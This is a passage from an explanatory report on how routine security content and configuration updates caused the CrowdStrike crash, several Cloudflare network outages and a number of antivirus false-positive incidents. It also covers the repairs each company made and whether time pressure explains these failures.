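| Test every field of a Template Type with a specific pattern | The crash, on a test machine during development | In place for all existing Template Types by 6 August and compulsory for new ones |
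| Make the validator reject rules that use more fields than the agent supplies | The faulty rule, before release | Validator restricted to wildcards in the 21st field by 6 August; a general check due by 19 August |
| Run each new rule in the interpreter itself before release | The crash, on a test machine in July | In place by 6 August |
| Release each rule in stages | The crash, in the first ring | In place by 6 August |

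CrowdStrike also corrected the original mistake, so the agent now supplies all 21 inputs, and checked that no other Template Type had the same mismatch. It began fuzz testing this Template Type and then others. Fuzz testing feeds a program large amounts of random or malformed data to see whether it fails. The company hired two outside security firms to review the agent's code and CrowdStrike's release process. The dates in the table come from CrowdStrike. In written answers to Congress after the hearing, the company confirmed that it had put the interpreter fixes into effect.

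Any one of the first five checks would have stopped this rule from crashing customers' computers. The interpreter's length check would have worked even if every test and the validator had missed the mistake, because it runs at the moment of the faulty read. The interpreter is written in C++, which does not check the length automatically when a program reads from a simple list, and adding such checks is a standard precaution in that language.

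CrowdStrike's least excusable omission was not running each rule in the interpreter before release. It had stress-tested the Template Type with a single rule, and after that only the validator checked new rules before they reached customers. The Stack, a technology news site, also concluded from the preliminary review that the company had relied on a validator where it needed real tests of how updates behaved on computers. Testing the July rule on one Windows machine would very probably have exposed the fault, because activity on a pipe was enough to trigger it.

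Unlike the other five, staged release does not require engineers to predict what might go wrong. A crash within minutes of loading a file is also the easiest fault to catch in a first ring. If CrowdStrike had sent the rule to 1% of the computers first and stopped there, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. Merritt Baer, a security executive, told VentureBeat that testing the update in an isolated environment and then releasing it in increments would have made the outage less catastrophic or prevented it. Representative Mark Green, who chaired the House committee, also believed that this one change would have prevented the outage.

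CrowdStrike could have learned this from a competitor. Representative Eric Swalwell reminded the hearing that a faulty update from Symantec, another security company, had also caused blue screens in 2007. Symantec then began to release updates incrementally, added automatic rollback and took code out of the kernel. Meyers said he believed that treating content updates as code was still not an industry standard in 2024. This is consistent with Swalwell's complaint that technology companies do not learn from one another's failures.

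### How CrowdStrike releases content now

At the September 2024 hearing, Meyers said that rules now pass through the same rings as the agent's code, and that customers can delay them longer on their most sensitive systems. CrowdStrike adds that after each move to a larger ring, engineers wait and collect data on crashes, performance and false alarms. If they find a problem, they return the machines to the earlier content.

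Meyers (2024) told a congressional subcommittee that these changes did not compromise CrowdStrike's ability to protect customers against fast-moving threats, and that the company would keep sending updates as often as the threats required. CrowdStrike therefore changed how it distributes updates without promising to send fewer.

CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) describes a Content Distribution System, built by July 2025, that moves releases through the rings automatically. It relies on "golden signals", a reliability engineering term for the few measurements that best show whether a service is healthy. A dashboard shows customers how far each release has progressed. CrowdStrike's developer documentation divides content into four categories, including rapid response and vulnerability management. Customers can assign each category to a different ring, so a computer can receive one kind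 of content early and another late.

The same account describes a new laboratory that tests thousands of combinations of operating systems, kernels, hardware and other companies' software. It also describes an agent that detects repeated crashes and automatically switches the computer to Safe Mode, which addresses the slowest part of the 2024 recovery. As part of this work, CrowdStrike appointed Amjad Hussain, a former Amazon and Microsoft engineering manager, as chief resilience officer in September 2025, reporting directly to the chief executive (CrowdStrike, 2025).

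The 2025 account is the company's report on its own progress, and it omits the size of each ring, the length of the waiting periods and the readings that stop a release. Without these figures, outsiders cannot calculate how many computers another bad rule would reach before the new system stopped it, or how much later a good rule now reaches the last customer.

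## Why did Cloudflare's security changes take down its network in 2019 and again in 2025?

In one outage in 2019 and two in 2025, Cloudflare used Quicksilver, its system for distributing changes quickly, to send a change to its security products across its whole network within seconds, and the software that received the change failed. After the 2019 outage, Cloudflare promised to release WAF rules in stages, but its engineers kept using Quicksilver for other kinds of configuration, and two of those changes caused the 2025 outages.

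Cloudflare's customers, unlike CrowdStrike's, had nothing to repair on their own computers, so their sites came back once Cloudflare undid the change. Nearly everything known about the causes comes from Cloudflare's own reports, which are unusually detailed and include some of the faulty code.

| Date | Duration | Traffic affected | Change | Release route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 July 2019 | 27 minutes | About 80% lost | A WAF rule in simulate mode | Review and tests, then everywhere in seconds |
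| 18 November 2025 | About 3 hours, and nearly 6 until every service recovered | Most core traffic (Cloudflare gave no percentage) | An automatic update to the bot filter's data file | A new file every five minutes, sent everywhere |
| 5 December 2025 | 25 minutes | Customers with about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic | Switching off an internal test tool | Global configuration system, everywhere in seconds |

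### July 2019: a pattern that exhausted the processors

On 2 July 2019 a Cloudflare engineer made a minor change to a WAF rule against cross-site scripting, an attack that plants malicious code in a web page to run in visitors' browsers. The rule was due to run in simulate mode, which blocks nothing. Reviewers approved the change, the automated tests passed, and at 13:42 UTC the release system sent it to every machine. The first alert came three minutes later. Processors handling web traffic were soon running at nearly 100% of capacity worldwide, and visitors to customers' sites saw error pages.

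The fault was in the rule's regular expression. In this notation, a dot matches any character and an asterisk allows any number of repetitions, so `.*` matches any stretch of text, including none. Graham-Cumming reduces the processor-intensive part of the rule to `.*.*=.*`, which means any text, then any text again, then an equals sign, then any text. A single `.*` before the equals sign would produce the same matches. With two, the matching program may have to try every way of dividing the text between them.

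The program begins by letting the first `.*` take as much text as possible. If no equals sign follows, it backtracks, which means giving back one character and trying again. For the text `x=x`, it looks for the equals sign six times:

| First `.*` takes | Second `.*` takes | Next character | Equals sign found? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `x=x` | nothing | none left | No |
| `x=` | `x` | none left | No |
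| `x=` | nothing | `x` | No |
| `x` | `=x` | none left | No |
| `x` | `=` | `x` | No |
| `x` | nothing | `=` | Yes |

The match takes 23 steps, counting every small operation, and 555 steps with 20 x's after the equals sign. A text with no equals sign takes even more, because the program has to try every division before it gives up. There are (n + 1)(n + 2)/2 ways to divide n characters between the two wildcards and an unused remainder, or 231 for 20 characters. The program then starts again from the second character, the third and so on, for a total of 1,771 attempts. Graham-Cumming counted 4,067 steps in this case. For 1,000 characters, the total is about 168 million attempts, and a firewall may be inspecting many requests at once.

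Ken Thompson published a way to avoid this in 1968. His method follows all the possible positions in the pattern at the same time and reads each character only once, so the work grows in proportion to the length of the text. Cloudflare's WAF used a matching engine without that guarantee. A few weeks earlier, engineers had also mistakenly removed a separate protection against excessive processor use while rewriting part of the WAF to use less processor time.

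The release procedure allowed a CPU-intensive rule to cause a global outage. Cloudflare had exempted WAF rules from staged rollout so that it could respond quickly to new attacks, but the written procedure also let routine, non-urgent changes like this one use the exemption.

At first, some engineers suspected a new kind of attack. By 14:00 they had traced the problem to the WAF, and two minutes later somebody proposed a "global terminate", which switches off one component worldwide. Carrying it out took another five minutes because Cloudflare's staff log in through the company's own products, which were down. Some had also lost access because a security feature disables the credentials of people who rarely use the control panel. Staff had to use a bypass that few had practised. The normal rollback of the rule would have taken longer because it required building the whole WAF twice. Traffic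 was back to normal by 14:09, but customers had no WAF until 14:52.

Graham-Cumming listed eleven causes and seven fixes. Cloudflare restored the processor protection and inspected its existing rules by hand within days. It planned to measure each rule's processor use during testing and to switch to an engine with a guaranteed running time by the end of July. Rules would go through the same staged rollout as other software, except when Cloudflare had to stop an attack in progress. It also promised an emergency way to run the customer dashboard outside its own network. Graham-Cumming believed these changes meant such an outage would "never recur".

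After the 2019 outage, Cloudflare promised to release web application firewall (WAF) rules in stages, but that promise did not cover the many other kinds of data it distributed through the same system. It went more than six years without another outage on that scale, and the next one did not involve a pattern that used too much CPU time.

### November 2025: a data file that grew too long

The machine-learning model in Cloudflare's bot filter scores each request using a list of traits called features. In 2025, Cloudflare's software queried a database every five minutes to rebuild the file listing these features, then sent the file to every machine so that the filter could keep up with new bots.

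At 11:05 UTC on 18 November, engineers changed the permissions on that database, and users could now see a second set of tables to which they already had implicit access. The query that built the feature file asked for the columns of a table by name without specifying a database. After the change, it also returned the columns of those underlying tables, and the duplicates more than doubled the length of the file.

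To save time, the proxy that handles customers' traffic reserves memory in advance for up to 200 features. The model was using about 60. Cloudflare's report says the bad file had more than 200, but does not explain how doubling a list of about 60 could produce that many.

Unlike CrowdStrike's interpreter, which had never checked the length of its list, Cloudflare's code detected that its file was too long, but the programmer had not written any instructions for that case. The code was written in Rust, a programming language designed to prevent memory errors, and used the command `unwrap`, which stops the program if an operation has returned an error. Each time the proxy stopped, visitors got an error page.

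At the time, Cloudflare was moving customers from an old version of the proxy to a new one written in Rust. The new version returned errors. The old version kept serving pages but gave every request a bot score of zero, so sites that block bots turned away large numbers of real visitors.

Engineers spent most of the outage diagnosing the fault. The database cluster was being updated gradually, and the query produced a bad file only when it ran on an updated part. Every five minutes the network could receive a good file or a bad one, so it recovered and failed again several times. This made the fault look like an attack, as did the coincidental failure of Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosts. The gradual update did not limit the damage, because even one updated part of the cluster could supply a bad file to the entire network.

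Engineers first focused on errors in Workers KV, a data storage service, but these were only a symptom. At 13:05 they got the service working again by bypassing the new proxy, which reduced the damage. By 13:37 they were confident that the feature file was the trigger. They stopped producing new files at 14:24, and by 14:30 they had sent out an old one and restarted the proxy. Axios (2025) listed itself, Canva, Politico and the outage tracker DownDetector among the affected sites. The November report dates the main failure from 11:20 to 14:30, which is three hours and ten minutes, but Cloudflare's later *Code Orange* plan gives about two hours and ten minutes without explaining the difference.

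Customers had trouble switching off the bot filter themselves because the dashboard's login page relied on Turnstile, Cloudflare's test for whether a visitor is human, which had failed with the rest of the network. Graham-Cumming had promised an emergency route to the dashboard six years earlier, but an outage could still lock customers out.

Cloudflare ended its report with plans to check its own configuration files as strictly as data from users, create more global kill switches, stop error reports from overloading its machines and review how each part of the proxy fails. The list did not include releasing configuration in stages, though Cloudflare discussed that with hundreds of customers over the following days.

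### December 2025: the kill switch that failed

The outage of 5 December began with an urgent security change that Cloudflare was releasing carefully. That week, researchers had disclosed a critical flaw, CVE-2025-55182, in React Server Components, part of a popular open-source web framework. The WAF reads the body of each request from a memory buffer, which held up to 128 kilobytes. Next.js, a widely used system built on React, accepts bodies of up to one megabyte by default. An attacker could presumably have hidden the harmful part of a request past the point where the WAF stopped reading.

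Cloudflare therefore began to enlarge the buffer to one megabyte, using its gradual release system. During the rollout, engineers noticed that an internal tool for testing WAF rules did not support the larger size. They did not need the tool at the time, and it had no effect on customers' traffic, so they turned it off through the global configuration system, which does not release changes in stages. The change went out at 08:47 UTC and reached every machine by 08:48.

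Cloudflare (2025) explains the failure that followed. A WAF rule has a filter, which selects requests, and an action, such as blocking or logging them. An "execute" action runs another set of rules. The test tool used a rule in the main set whose "execute" action ran a separate set of experimental rules. To turn the tool off, engineers applied a kill switch to that rule. They followed the written procedure and had used the kill switch several times in past incidents, but nobody had applied it to a rule with an "execute" action.

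The kill switch worked, and the proxy skipped the experimental rules. When the proxy then gathered the results of all the rules, the code tried to add the results of any rule marked "execute" to a record that running the rule would have created. Because the proxy had skipped the rule, the record did not exist, and trying to use it caused an error. Visitors received an error instead of the page.

This mistake had been in the code for many years. It affected only customers who were still on the old proxy and used Cloudflare's standard set of WAF rules, but almost all their requests failed. The new proxy handled the same situation correctly. In November, however, the new proxy had returned errors while the old one kept serving pages, so moving customers from one to the other would not have prevented both outages.

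Automatic alerts arrived at 08:50, and engineers reversed the change at 09:11. The fix reached the whole network within a minute by the same fast path that had spread the fault. Engineers spent most of the 25 minutes finding the cause and getting access to the controls. *Code Orange* acknowledges that in both 2025 outages Cloudflare's own security systems blocked staff from tools they needed, as they had in 2019.

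Cloudflare had not finished its main fixes when the December outage happened, 17 days after the November one. It was still working on staged release and quick rollback for threat data and configuration, on emergency access, and on replacing code that dropped requests whenever it read a bad file. Cloudflare believed these changes would have helped prevent the December outage.

In 17 days, Cloudflare could hardly have rebuilt the process for releasing all its configuration. But it could have told its engineers to use the global system only in emergencies until the work was done, which would have required no new software. The system was already under review, and the engineers could have waited to turn off an unused test tool. After the December outage, Cloudflare locked down all changes to its network until it had better ways to limit and reverse them.

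### The repair programme and the outage of February 2026

Cloudflare published its repair plan, "Code Orange: Fail Small", on 19 December 2025. A Code Orange takes priority over all other work at the company, which had declared one only once before. By the end of March 2026, Cloudflare planned to roll out configuration changes in stages, as it did with software, define how every system that handles traffic should respond to errors, and give staff reliable access during emergencies.

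On 20 February 2026, a change made as part of that work caused another outage, which affected customers who bring their own internet addresses to Cloudflare. Cloudflare announces blocks of these addresses, called prefixes, to other networks so that traffic for them comes to Cloudflare. If it stops announcing a prefix, other networks cannot find a route to the customer's services.

Cloudflare staff used to remove prefixes by hand when customers asked, which was risky because they were working directly on the live system. Engineers wrote a program to do it instead, which regularly requested the list of prefixes marked for deletion and deleted them.

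Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, traced the fault to a single request, in which the program included the label `pending_delete` but gave it no value. The server treated the empty value as if the label were absent and returned every customer's prefixes, which the program then began to delete. Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software failures, explains in *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* (2026) that the programmer had included a filter, but in a form that the server ignored. Hochstein had at first taken the fault for the familiar mistake of leaving a filter out of a database query.

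The program started at 17:56 UTC and had withdrawn about 1,100 of the 4,306 customer-owned prefixes, roughly 25%, when an engineer stopped it at 18:46. It worked through the list piece by piece, so the damage spread far more slowly than in the 2025 outages. At that rate, deleting all the prefixes would have taken more than three hours. But no automatic check stopped it, and the engineers responsible for the address system were not called until 25 minutes after the first deletions.

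Recovery was slower than in December because the program had deleted data. Some customers restored their own service by announcing their addresses again in the dashboard. Cloudflare had restored about 800 prefixes by around 20:20. For the other 300, the program had also deleted the records of which Cloudflare products should handle the traffic, and engineers finished sending those settings back to every machine at 23:03. Tuber and Trumic put the total duration at 6 hours and 7 minutes, though by their timeline the effects lasted 5 hours and 7 minutes.

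Cloudflare's tests covered the steps a customer would take to manage a prefix, but not a program deleting prefixes without a customer's instruction. The staged rollout for address changes was still being built. Cloudflare had therefore automated a dangerous action before finishing the necessary safeguards. In Hochstein's more sympathetic interpretation, the engineers were trying to make a risky manual job safer, but their automation had a bug.

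Tuber and Trumic promised to require a stricter format for such requests and to save copies of the address settings so that engineers can quickly restore a working version. They also promised a circuit breaker that automatically stops changes when they happen too quickly or affect too many customers. If the program made withdrawals at a steady rate, a limit of, say, 20 without human approval would have stopped it about a minute after it started.

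Besides the February outage, an error in an automated routing policy on 22 January caused a router in Miami to leak routes to other networks, according to Cloudflare's list of its incident reports.

### What the programme had changed by May 2026

Cloudflare announced on 1 May 2026, a month after the original deadline, that the Code Orange work was complete. Its most important product was Snapstone, a system for releasing configuration in stages. Before Snapstone, teams could stage configuration, but each had to do a lot of work to set it up, and many had not.

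Snapstone packages a configuration change and releases it in stages, as Cloudflare does with new software, starting with the company's own employees. Before the release, the team responsible decides which measurements will show a problem, how long to wait between stages and what to do if a stage fails. Monitoring software compares the measurements with the team's limits at each stage. If a stage fails, the system automatically returns the machines to the previous version and can alert the team.

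A package can contain any unit of configuration a team chooses, including a data file like the one that failed in November or a switch like the one in December. An early stage would probably have exposed both faults, since they caused errors on a large share of requests within minutes. A fault that builds up slowly would be harder to catch.

Cloudflare's completion notice gives no figure for how long a staged change takes to reach the whole network. The bot filter is a difficult case because its software used to produce a new file every five minutes. If a rollout takes longer than that, several rollouts have to overlap, or the filter has to wait longer for new data. Cloudflare already overlaps releases of the system that runs customers' code, and updated that system more than 50 times in one week in April. The notice also says that internal changes avoid instant release "in most cases", so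 some exceptions remain.

If a bad change still gets through, Cloudflare's products should now keep using their last working configuration where they can ("fail stale"). Otherwise, they should let traffic through ("fail open") or block it ("fail closed"), as their engineers have chosen. In *Code Orange*, Cloudflare identified two places where a planned response to errors would have contained the November fault. The code that read the feature file could have used tested default values, and the proxy could have let requests through when the bot filter stopped.

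Letting requests through safely also requires a sensible substitute for the missing information. In November, the old proxy kept serving pages but gave visitors a bot score of zero, which many customers' rules treated as a reason to block them. For those customers, the filter in effect failed closed. The plan therefore called for giving traffic a "passable classification".

Cloudflare has begun running separate copies of some services for different groups of customers, to limit how many customers any remaining fault affects. A bad change to the system that runs customers' code should now affect only a small percentage of free customers before the software detects and reverses it.

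The Codex is a set of mandatory engineering rules for the code itself. One rule bans `unwrap`, the command behind the November crash, outside tests and build scripts. AI tools check all code against the rules and flag possible violations for additional human review. Cloudflare thinks the rules would have stopped both 2025 faults before release. This is easy to believe for `unwrap`, which a simple text search can find. The December mistake was harder to spot because the code looked reasonable to anyone who didn't know that a kill switch could skip the firewall rule.

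Cloudflare also expanded emergency access. Before the programme, only a handful of people could use the "break glass" routes, which give staff extra privileges in a crisis, and those routes reached few tools. Cloudflare has now built backup ways to log in to 18 important services, along with emergency scripts and other tools, and more than 200 people practised using them in a drill on 7 April 2026. A dedicated team now writes to customers at regular intervals during an outage, such as every 30 or 60 minutes. Graham-Cumming identified the lack of practice as a problem in 2019, so repeating the drills will probably matter more than the number of services with backup logins.

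### The record since the repairs

As of October 2026, Cloudflare's blog listed no report of a major outage at the company after February. It did describe a failure elsewhere that tested the principle of failing stale. On 5 May, DENIC, which runs Germany's .de internet addresses, published faulty security signatures that made millions of sites unreachable. Cloudflare's public address-lookup service reduced the effect by continuing to use older answers it had stored.

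Smaller faults remain common. Pingoru's *Cloudflare Outage History*, which collects notices from Cloudflare's status page, reports 78 to 101 incidents a month from April to October 2026. Those it recorded from 28 October to 4 November were all minor, and each affected a single region or a few products. On 20 November the dashboard and related control systems had problems in the European Union, but outages.live's *Cloudflare* (2026) reported that the security features on Cloudflare's network kept working.

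None of these incidents resembles the outages of 2019 and 2025, in which one change disabled a large part of the network within minutes. That is encouraging, but seven months is a short test, since Cloudflare went more than six years between the first and second of those outages under the old system.

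## Is time pressure what causes these failures?

Most of the people who released the faulty updates at CrowdStrike and Cloudflare were not hurrying to stop an attacker. CrowdStrike presented its July 2024 rules as a routine release, and the Cloudflare engineer whose rule exhausted the company's processors in 2019 was making a minor change. Time pressure seems to have mattered earlier, when vendors set up release routes that skipped checks for urgent updates, then used the same routes for routine ones. But two companies are a small sample, and other vendors have had similar accidents.

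### Faulty updates at other vendors

On 21 April 2010 the antivirus company McAfee sent customers its daily file of signatures, the patterns that identify known malware. One signature wrongly identified `svchost.exe`, a Windows program that runs many background services, as a virus. On computers with Windows XP Service Pack 3, McAfee's software removed or quarantined the program, and the computers lost their network connection or kept restarting. McAfee withdrew the file within hours, but technicians often had to repair computers in person, because those without a network connection could not download a correction.

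McAfee explained the mistake in a document for customers that Ed Bott published at ZDNet. Staff had skipped the usual peer review of the signature. The risk assessment was also inadequate, and a better one might have led to more tests. None of the test machines ran Service Pack 3 with the version of McAfee's product that failed. It is unclear whether staff skipped the review because they were in a hurry.

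Webroot, another antivirus company, sent out a rule on 24 April 2017 that treated legitimate Windows files as malware. It withdrew the rule after 13 minutes, but by then the software had quarantined files at many small businesses. The firms that manage those businesses' computers spent days restoring the files.

Several of the other known cases involve Microsoft Defender, which comes with Windows and runs on so many computers that users notice its faults quickly. In September 2019 Microsoft tried to fix a problem with System File Checker, a tool that looks for damaged Windows files. The new version of Defender made some malware scans fail after a few minutes, and Microsoft repaired it within the week, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft Patches Severe Windows Defender Bug*. In April 2020 a content update crashed Defender during full scans, according to Neowin's *Microsoft quickly fixes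 bug that caused Defender to crash*. DT Next's *Microsoft fixes bug that triggered Defender to crash during full scan* (2020) reports that users traced the crash to file names containing two dots.

On 13 January 2023, a faulty Defender rule, meant to stop malicious Office macros, deleted shortcuts from the Start menu and taskbar on customers' computers. Microsoft reversed the rule the same day, but that did not bring the shortcuts back. The next day, Microsoft published a script to recreate them for common programs.

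The clearest case of haste is a rule that Microsoft added to Defender in April 2026. That month, the certificate issuer DigiCert revoked 60 code-signing certificates, which vouch for the maker of a program, after a security incident. Several were linked to a campaign that spread data-stealing software. *Microsoft Defender Bug Triggers False Malware Alerts for DigiCert Certificates* (Underhill, 2026) reports that Microsoft added the rule on 30 April to protect customers quickly, and that it was too broad. It also matched DigiCert's root certificates, which let Windows trust the other certificates the company issues. On some computers, Defender removed these root certificates from the list of trusted certificates. Some organisations mistook the alerts for a real infection and rebuilt whole systems.

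Hanspal (2026), writing for DigiCert in *Microsoft Defender incorrectly flagged DigiCert root certificates as malware*, said that the error was in Microsoft's detection logic and that an update should restore the certificates automatically. By 3 May, users were reporting that a new update worked (PiunikaWeb, 2026). Checking the rule against the certificates Windows already trusts would probably have exposed the mistake in seconds. Microsoft did not say in its brief statement whether it had such a check.

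### Microsoft Defender in August 2026

WinFuture's *Windows Defender* (2026) attributed another Defender failure to Microsoft's attempt to fix a flaw that a researcher had published. This explanation became common, but the dates and version numbers make it doubtful that the attempted fix broke the virus scanner.

The case began on 9 June, the day of Microsoft's monthly security release, when a researcher who uses the name Nightmare Eclipse published code that exploited a Defender flaw nicknamed RoguePlanet. The flaw could give an intruder with ordinary access to a Windows computer System rights, the highest level of control. The attack did not always work because it relied on a race condition, in which the outcome depends on which of two operations finishes first.

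Microsoft acknowledged the flaw on 16 June and fixed it on 8 July, according to Malwarebytes' *ShieldBreak bypasses Microsoft's patch for earlier Defender flaw* (2026). SecurityWeek later dated the fix to 19 July, but that must be wrong, because TechSpot's *Microsoft's patch for a Windows Defender 0-day* (2026) described problems with the fix on 12 July. Nightmare Eclipse had found that the new protective code could leak eight bytes of data when Defender opened certain files. An attacker with a specially prepared file server might use this to fill the disk by making Defender quarantine enormous files.

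On the day of the August release, the same researcher published ShieldBreak, which got around the July fix by a different method. *Microsoft Scrambles To Patch ShieldBreak Zero-Day Flaw In Windows Defender* (Harper, 2026) reports the researcher's claim of "a 100% success rate". Microsoft acknowledged the flaw on 14 August, rated attacks as likely, though it knew of none, and wrote that it was working on "a high quality security update" (quoted in *CVE-2026-69414 Detail*, an entry in NVD, the US government's database of software flaws).

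Defender's scans began to crash on Tuesday 18 August. Quick and full scans stopped within seconds or near the end, and offline scans, which run outside the normal Windows session, froze at around 90%, according to CyberInsider. Continuous malware protection may have kept working, but many administrators suspected an infection until they reproduced the crash on other machines, and some users reinstalled Windows. Microsoft ended the crashes with a new definition file, which Defender uses to recognise malware. Windows Central's *Is Microsoft Defender crashing on your PC?* recommended the new file on 19 August, and Microsoft later confirmed the repair, according to SC Media's *Microsoft Defender bug causing crashes resolved*.

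Microsoft released its fix for ShieldBreak on 3 September, and its advisory lists version 1.1.26080.3 of Defender's scanning engine as the first with the flaw repaired (Microsoft, 2026). The August crashes occurred on two earlier versions, 1.1.26070.7 and 1.1.26080.2, so the September fix cannot have caused them. They stopped when a computer received new definitions or went back to older ones. Microsoft may have rushed out a detection rule against the published attack code, which would fit the timing, but CyberInsider found nothing in users' reports to establish a connection. WinFuture warned that undoing the update would reopen the flaw, but by Microsoft's dates the flaw had not yet been fixed.

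About a week after the September fix, Nightmare Eclipse published ShieldCrash, which reportedly bypasses it. SecurityWeek's *New 'ShieldCrash' Zero-Day Exploit Targets Microsoft Defender* (2026) reports the researcher's claim that attackers can still gain full System rights. SOCRadar's *ShieldCrash PoC* (2026) notes that the published code only reads protected files. Microsoft had not confirmed the bypass by 10 September. Ensar Seker, SOCRadar's security chief, told SecurityWeek that two bypassed fixes in a row suggest the component needs a broader redesign.

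Microsoft took 29 days to fix RoguePlanet and 23 to fix ShieldBreak. That is quick for a change to an engine on hundreds of millions of computers, but it left time for testing. Haste can produce a fix that blocks only the demonstrated attack, but so can misunderstanding how far the flaw extends or being reluctant to redesign a component that so many computers depend on. The public evidence does not show which was the cause here.

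### Eleven incidents compared

The table covers these seven cases, the CrowdStrike crash and the three outages that disabled much of Cloudflare's network. "Probably" means that the vendor has not named the missing check and that it was inferred from the fault.

| Incident | Was this change urgent? | Which check was missing? | Skipped that day or never built? | How long did repair take? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
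| McAfee, April 2010 | Apparently not; a daily file | Peer review; a test on the Windows version that failed | Review skipped; test never built | Days, often by hand |
| Webroot, April 2017 | Not known | Probably a trial on ordinary Windows files | Not known | 13 minutes to withdraw the rule, days to restore files |
| Cloudflare, July 2019 | No | Processor limit; staged rollout | Limit removed by mistake weeks earlier; rules exempt from staging | 27 minutes |
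| Defender, September 2019 | No; an ordinary bug fix | Probably a complete scan | Not known | Less than a week |
| Defender, April 2020 | No sign of it | Probably a scan of unusual file names | Not known | Probably days |
| Defender, January 2023 | No sign of it | Probably a trial on ordinary shortcuts | Not known | Rule reversed the same day; shortcuts took longer |
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | No | A run in the real interpreter; staged rollout | Never built | 78 minutes to withdraw the file, about 10 days to recover |
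| Cloudflare, November 2025 | No | Safe handling of an overlong file; staged rollout | Never built | About 3 hours, nearly 6 for every service |
| Cloudflare, December 2025 | No, though it supported an urgent change | Test of the kill switch on this kind of rule; staged rollout | Never built for this route | 25 minutes |
| Defender, April 2026 | Yes | Probably a comparison with trusted certificates | Not known | Up to 3 days |
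| Defender, August 2026 | Possibly | Probably a complete scan | Not known | About a day |

It is reasonably clear whether the change was urgent in six cases: the CrowdStrike crash, the three Cloudflare outages and the Defender failures of September 2019 and April 2026. Only the April 2026 Defender change was urgent. CrowdStrike's and Cloudflare's admissions that their changes were routine are fairly credible, because urgency would have been a good excuse.

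All four changes at those two companies were routine, and all four reached the whole network or customer base by a route with no staged rollout. Staff at both companies followed the written procedure. Only the McAfee case has evidence that somebody skipped a required check on the day. Telling engineers to slow down and follow the process would have prevented few of these failures, because the process itself was usually at fault.

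But the table contains only failures, so it cannot show whether urgent changes are riskier than routine ones. Comparing them requires knowing how many of each kind the vendors sent, which they do not publish. If one update in ten is urgent, then one urgent failure against five routine ones makes an urgent update about 1.8 times as likely to fail as a routine one. If one in a hundred is urgent, it is about 20 times as likely to fail. Six cases are too few for either number to mean much, but urgent changes could still be dangerous even though most of the listed failures came from routine ones.

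The table also omits urgent updates that worked, such as Cloudflare's SharePoint rule of May 2019, and attacks that succeeded because a rule arrived too late. Those attacks show up as breaches, and nobody traces them back to a vendor's careful testing.

### How pressure can remove checks

Cloudflare's 2019 account describes how an emergency route, an exemption meant for attacks, became the normal one for routine firewall rules. An engineer who takes the fast path saves hours of waiting while customers bear most of the risk, so routine work probably drifts towards that path unless something stops it. The December 2025 outage followed the same pattern with the global configuration system.

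CrowdStrike sent every rule through the fast path and defended this mainly by arguing that content was only configuration. The claim that time pressure led it to leave out staged release is therefore an inference.

The CrowdStrike evidence better supports another mechanism, in which people take a run of safe releases as proof of safety. CrowdStrike trusted the July rules partly because four earlier releases had worked. Those releases had not each tested something different. Even if they had, four successes in a row would still happen about one time in twenty with a failure rate as high as 53% per release (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05).

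Even the decade without such an incident that Meyers cited to Congress does not rule out an average of one every three or four years. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, if something has not happened in ten years, a true rate of up to three times in ten years is still plausible at the usual 95% level.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a related process in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), on the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers had seen damage to the seals on the rocket boosters in earlier flights, and because each flight came back safely, they gradually accepted the damage as normal. She called this the normalisation of deviance. The CrowdStrike case differs in that no earlier release had given a warning. People can also become overconfident without a deadline, although a deadline makes a reassuring record more tempting to accept.

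Cloudflare's reports also describe unfinished safety work. The emergency dashboard route it promised in 2019 did not help customers in November 2025, and the fixes it listed after that outage were not ready when the next one happened. It is plausible that engineers put this work off because they were busy with faster or more profitable projects, but Cloudflare has not said so.

CrowdStrike had new tests and staged release in place within 18 days of its disaster, and Cloudflare restored its processor protection within days of its own in 2019. These companies could evidently have built the checks earlier with modest effort. Either they had never felt the need, or they kept giving other work priority. For most of the checks, what they wrote fits the first explanation better, though the two are hard to tell apart from outside.

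None of the eleven incident histories lists reviewers falling behind as a cause. Cloudflare's reviewers read and approved the faulty rule in 2019, when the whole company was making about eight rule changes a day. The evidence that reviewers cannot keep up comes from software development in general, and it is growing because AI writes so much code. DX, a company that sells tools for measuring engineers' productivity, found that AI wrote more than half of merged code (code accepted into the main version of a program). DX's *AI in engineering* (2026) also discusses concerns about larger changes, lower confidence in them and failure rates. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that Spotify's monthly merged changes more than doubled as its engineers adopted AI, which led the company to review its quality controls and change how it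 handles testing and rollback capacity.

Customers who test patches before installing them face a similar load. Schell (2026) writes in *December 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* that Microsoft reported 1,093 flaws in November 2026, one of which attackers were already using. Schell works for Ivanti, which sells patching software. By his figures, the number of flaws reported in 2026 was already 114% above the total for 2025, but the number of patches in Ivanti's catalogue had risen by only 22%. Since one patch often fixes many flaws, testing work is growing much more slowly than the number of reported flaws. Schell still warns customers not to "patch recklessly", and advises them to develop a quick acceptance test using less important systems.

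### How often security fixes are faulty

Studies of code repositories give a rough idea of how often a fix goes wrong. In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches* (2017), Frank Li and Vern Paxson examined more than 4,000 fixes for over 3,000 flaws in open-source software. Of the fixes they checked by hand, about 7% did not fully close the flaw, and about 5% harmed the software in some other way.

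Zuoning Yin, Ding Yuan and colleagues found higher rates in *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (2011), with between 14.8% and 24.4% of sampled fixes wrong in Linux, two other open-source operating systems and a commercial one. They sampled fixes for bugs found after release and did not limit the sample to security bugs, which may explain part of the difference. Of the wrong fixes, 43% caused crashes, hangs, corrupted data or security problems. Programmers who had never worked on the file before wrote 27% of the wrong fixes.

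That last figure points to a cause other than speed. A programmer who does not know the code can write a bad fix even with plenty of time. But the two causes can combine, since a team in a hurry gives the job to whoever is free.

Incomplete fixes also help attackers directly. Maddie Stone of Project Zero, Google's team for finding unknown flaws, counted 18 flaws that attackers used in the first half of 2022 before a fix existed. At least nine were variants of flaws vendors had already patched. The sequence from RoguePlanet to ShieldBreak is the same kind of failure, but it involved a researcher rather than attackers.

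These studies cover changes to program code, and nobody seems to have published a comparable failure rate for detection rules. They also do not compare hurried fixes with unhurried ones. That comparison would require knowing how long each team spent testing, which a code repository doesn't record.

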